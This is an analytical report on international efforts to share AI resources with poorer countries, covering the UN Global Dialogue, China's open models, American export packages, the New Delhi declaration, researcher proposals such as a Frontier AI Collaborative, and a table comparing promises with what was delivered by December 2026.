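Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations did not negotiate a text, and nobody made a pledge. According to the UN's innovation network, the co-chairs saw agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and that countries need "capacity, not access alone". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary includes calls for more investment in all three.

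The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues in July pointed out that the General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after that one.

*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, concludes that this process cannot bind the United States or China. It describes small groups of countries that pool their computers and expertise as more promising, and cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a similar proposal from participants at a November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. They want governments, companies and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips, but have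 not yet agreed on how to divide the chips.

### China's open models

China offers far more that recipients can copy, and its officials present open models as a tool for development. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government think tank, said that "Open source is good for all countries and all groups and all people". Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) describes the implied contrast with leading American models, which can be expensive and come with restrictions. Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives spoke at the same event.

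At the UN, China and Zambia lead the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Its May 2026 meeting drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations. Chen Jiachang, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, told them that China's open-source community had gathered 170,000 models and served 20 million developers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The model count probably includes many adaptations of the same few models, and the developer count doesn't show how many live in poorer countries.

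A ministry in Lusaka can, however, download the models today. Chinese companies paid most of the cost of developing them, for their own commercial reasons. The Chinese government has not promised that the companies will continue, and its draft export rules might require a licence for the largest new releases.

China has also offered help that cannot be copied, such as training programmes. In September 2024 its foreign minister presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which included ten such programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2026, China's economic planning agency published a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. The organisation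 could eventually entitle its members to help, but so far its founders have mainly agreed to create it.

### American packages for sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". Its stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health and farming. Federal agencies can support a sale with loans, guarantees or insurance. The Commerce Department opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies for comments.

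The package combines copyable and scarce resources in one sale. A health ministry may mainly want the chips, but its supplier can include a closed model that runs only as a service, and applications written for that model. The ministry would then find it harder to switch models, even if the weights of an equally good one were free. A contract gives the buyer more legal protection than a declaration, but American export law takes precedence over the contract, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in a separate article that the embargo had damaged hopes of exporting American AI.

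The United States runs a second initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. The State Department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, the first of which is a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. The system is meant to protect the supply chain and does little to give poorer countries AI of their own, though it may help Panama's customs officers.

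### The New Delhi declaration

India made the sharing of AI resources one of the main themes of its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit was the first in the series of global AI summits held in the Global South, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) by the South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources. It also refers to a Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful AI projects that other countries can adapt and that governments can support at very little cost.

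That probably helps explain the long list of signatories. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris, although the text and the politics had also changed by New Delhi. India did not offer its pool of cheap chips, which serves its own researchers and start-ups and would have cost far more to share.

### Designs from researchers

Researchers have proposed institutions that could promise more. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or obtain leading AI systems and distribute them to societies that lack them. Several of these researchers work or worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which might supply AI systems to such a body. Another, Duncan Snidal, is a theorist of relative gains.

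The Collaborative would share both kinds of resource. It could provide a model to each additional country at almost no extra cost, but Ho and colleagues also want it to support education, infrastructure and local businesses. They compare it with Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which combine public and private money. They leave open what would oblige members to keep paying.

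A Collaborative could train its own models more cheaply if it accepted a delay. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality becomes about ten times cheaper every two years. On that trend, a model that costs $100 million in compute today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. By then, however, companies may be giving away equally good models.

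Ho and colleagues also name the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent. The bank holds low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy reactor fuel on the market. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a country that breaks the rules will eventually need the bank again, whereas a country that has received model weights can keep using them without coming back. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that access to AI could attract states into a system of safety rules. This would work only if the Collaborative hosted its best models itself. Ho and colleagues expect two main difficulties. General-purpose models can also do harm, which limits how widely the Collaborative could distribute them, and many countries lack the skills and infrastructure to benefit.

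Adan and colleagues account for that first difficulty in their Oxford framework, which has three pillars. Redistribution involves money, which is scarce, while technology transfer involves much that can be copied. The third pillar, non-proliferation, applies mostly to what can be copied, because it concerns which models should stay private. The framework also sets out what poorer countries need before they can benefit. Governments would choose among its options, and their choices would determine who pays and what commitments bind them.

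### What recipients ask for

In September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who told the Security Council that "developing countries cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She also objected to these countries being given standards they had little part in writing. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked that every country have the chance to build and test AI, as well as use it, on its own terms.

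Open weights meet part of these demands, because a country can adapt the weights. But a country that wants to train its own large model also needs thousands of chips, which are scarce.

Two civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), written for the Geneva meeting. The demands include "Invest in the development of global public compute" and "End AI extractivism". The groups use "extractivism" to mean an economy that takes minerals, energy, data and cheap labour from poorer countries without giving them power over the results. They also want AI cooperation to follow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Climate negotiators use this principle to mean that all countries share a duty, but those that did more damage or have more money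 should do more. The forum calls it a "ground norm" for AI governance in its own submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Under this principle, compute would be something that rich countries owe, a view that Wiaterek and Snoeij's criticism of the word "sharing" also points towards.

Other proposals aim to make access to AI more dependable. T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, warns in *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) that a few providers can withdraw access to AI. It recommends binding access rights and contract terms that guarantee continuity. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, Guterres made a related appeal in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries. Such rights matter most for cloud services and APIs. South Centre asks in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for existing commitments to come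 with financing and measurable progress.

Some needed resources could be copied but have no commercial buyer. Leading speech recognition systems get less than 6% of words wrong in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, according to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). Better recordings could reduce that gap for every developer. Badr Jafar, an Emirati envoy who helped launch a white paper on the subject, thinks philanthropists should pay for such data and for the people who maintain a system after its trial ends. He said that trust, skills and institutions cannot cross a border as quickly as an AI model can.

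### Promises compared with deliveries

| Proposal | Resources | Copyable or scarce | Who pays | What binds the giver | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | Open models, open data, compute, skills | Both | Not settled | Nothing | A scientific panel, one Dialogue, a network of 27 centres |
| Global Fund for AI | Skills, data, models, compute | Mostly scarce by cost | Voluntary donors | Nothing, unless donors sign long-term pledges | No money |
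| Regional chip pools (Bridgetown) | Compute | Scarce | Governments, companies, philanthropies | Nothing | A proposal |
| China's open models | Weights and software | Copyable | Mostly Chinese companies | Nothing, though licences protect existing copies | Many models, free to download |
| China's training and new organisation | Teaching, cooperation on computing | Scarce | Mainly the Chinese government | A founding agreement | Training courses, 29 signatures |
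| American AI exports | Chips, cloud services, models, applications | Both, sold together | The buyer, with American loans or insurance | Contracts, subject to export law | A programme open since October 2025 |
| New Delhi declaration | AI projects to adapt, basic resources | Mostly copyable | Not settled | Nothing | A declaration |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Models, education, infrastructure | Both | Public and private partners | Not settled | A proposal |
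| Oxford framework | Money, technology, training | Both | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | A proposal |

Copyable resources have come sooner. Good open models were available before the UN had written its report on the fund, and they have improved several times while the fund has waited for money. But companies released almost all of these models for their own reasons, not to fulfil a promise between governments, and China's officials then presented them as a contribution to development. Their early arrival is evidence that copying makes sharing quick and cheap, but only weak evidence that governments agree more easily to share resources that can be copied.

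It is impossible to judge whether governments have kept such promises better, because they have made so few that are specific enough to break. The offers that include numbers are for scarce resources, such as China's ten training programmes and the American grants. Declarations about open models and data name no dataset, date or government that has to act. Countries could have promised, for example, to publish certain speech recordings by a certain year or to pay for the successor to a model that a company stops releasing, but none of the offers in the table includes a firm promise of this kind.
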